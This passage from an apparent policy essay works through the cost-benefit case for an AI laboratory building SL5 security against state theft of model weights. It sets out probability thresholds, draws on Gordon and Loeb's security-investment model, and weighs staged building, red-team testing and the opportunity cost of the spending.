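Preparing can beat waiting even if H isn't enormous. If H is 50, preparing is better when p is above about 7 per cent. If H is 20, only five times the harm from a theft with fading gains, p has to be above 33 per cent. Someone who thinks H is 20 and p is 8 per cent should therefore reject even the 1 unit for preparation. The rule also limits spending for any given estimate. With the laboratory's original numbers and p = 8 per cent, protection that cuts the chance of theft by 0.4 is worth at most 4.7 units. The rule can't show that 100 is the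 right value for H, and no experiment is likely to settle that.

Another objection is that nobody has shown how well SL5 works. For q to be 0.4, the laboratory must stop most of the thefts that a leading state would otherwise carry out, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether this is possible. If q is 0.1, building SL5 is worth the money when p is above 48 per cent. If q is 0.05, it isn't worth the money even if gains are certain to compound.

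Gordon and Loeb found that a firm may be right to spend little on protecting its most vulnerable information. In one of their two families of functions, spending does the most good at middling levels of risk. With the values they chose, a firm should invest only if an attack has between about a 10 and a 70 per cent chance of success. Above 70 per cent, a given sum barely lowers the risk. If the strongest states could break into any laboratory that does useful research, a laboratory would do better to accept the risk of theft by those states and spend the money on something else.

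Building in stages is a partial answer, because it gives a laboratory time to learn about q as well as p. Suppose SL5 is equally likely to cut the chance of theft by 0.4 or not at all, and tests show which is true before the laboratory pays the remaining 5 units. If SL5 fails the tests, the laboratory falls back on the measures it would have used after a late start. Building in stages is then better than waiting if p is above about 7 per cent, and better than building everything now at any p.

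A team hired to attack a prototype can show that it is weak, but if the team fails, a state with more money and better spies might still succeed. Years without a detected theft would also prove little. Such tests can help the laboratory rule out some bad designs, but it will still have to estimate q partly by judgement.

The money might also do more good against likelier dangers, such as misuse of models that can already hack. SL5 deserves priority only if it has a positive net benefit and does more good than the best alternative. Suppose the laboratory could prevent 8 units of harm by spending the same 5 units on another danger. SL5 would then have to prevent more than 8 units, which requires p to be above 17 per cent. If smaller sums spent elsewhere do proportionally as much good, the threshold for preparing rises from 3 per cent to about 5.

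Spending on a more likely danger isn't always better, because its harm may be smaller or harder to prevent. The alternatives also don't always compete for the same resources. Part of what a laboratory gives up for SL5 is research time, which it can't turn into a budget for a team working on biological weapons. Some SL5 measures also reduce other dangers, since an isolated network contains misbehaving agents and better staff vetting makes sabotage less likely. If 2 of the 5 units pay for measures that the laboratory needs anyway, the extra cost of SL5 is 3 units, and it is worthwhile if p is above about 4 per cent.
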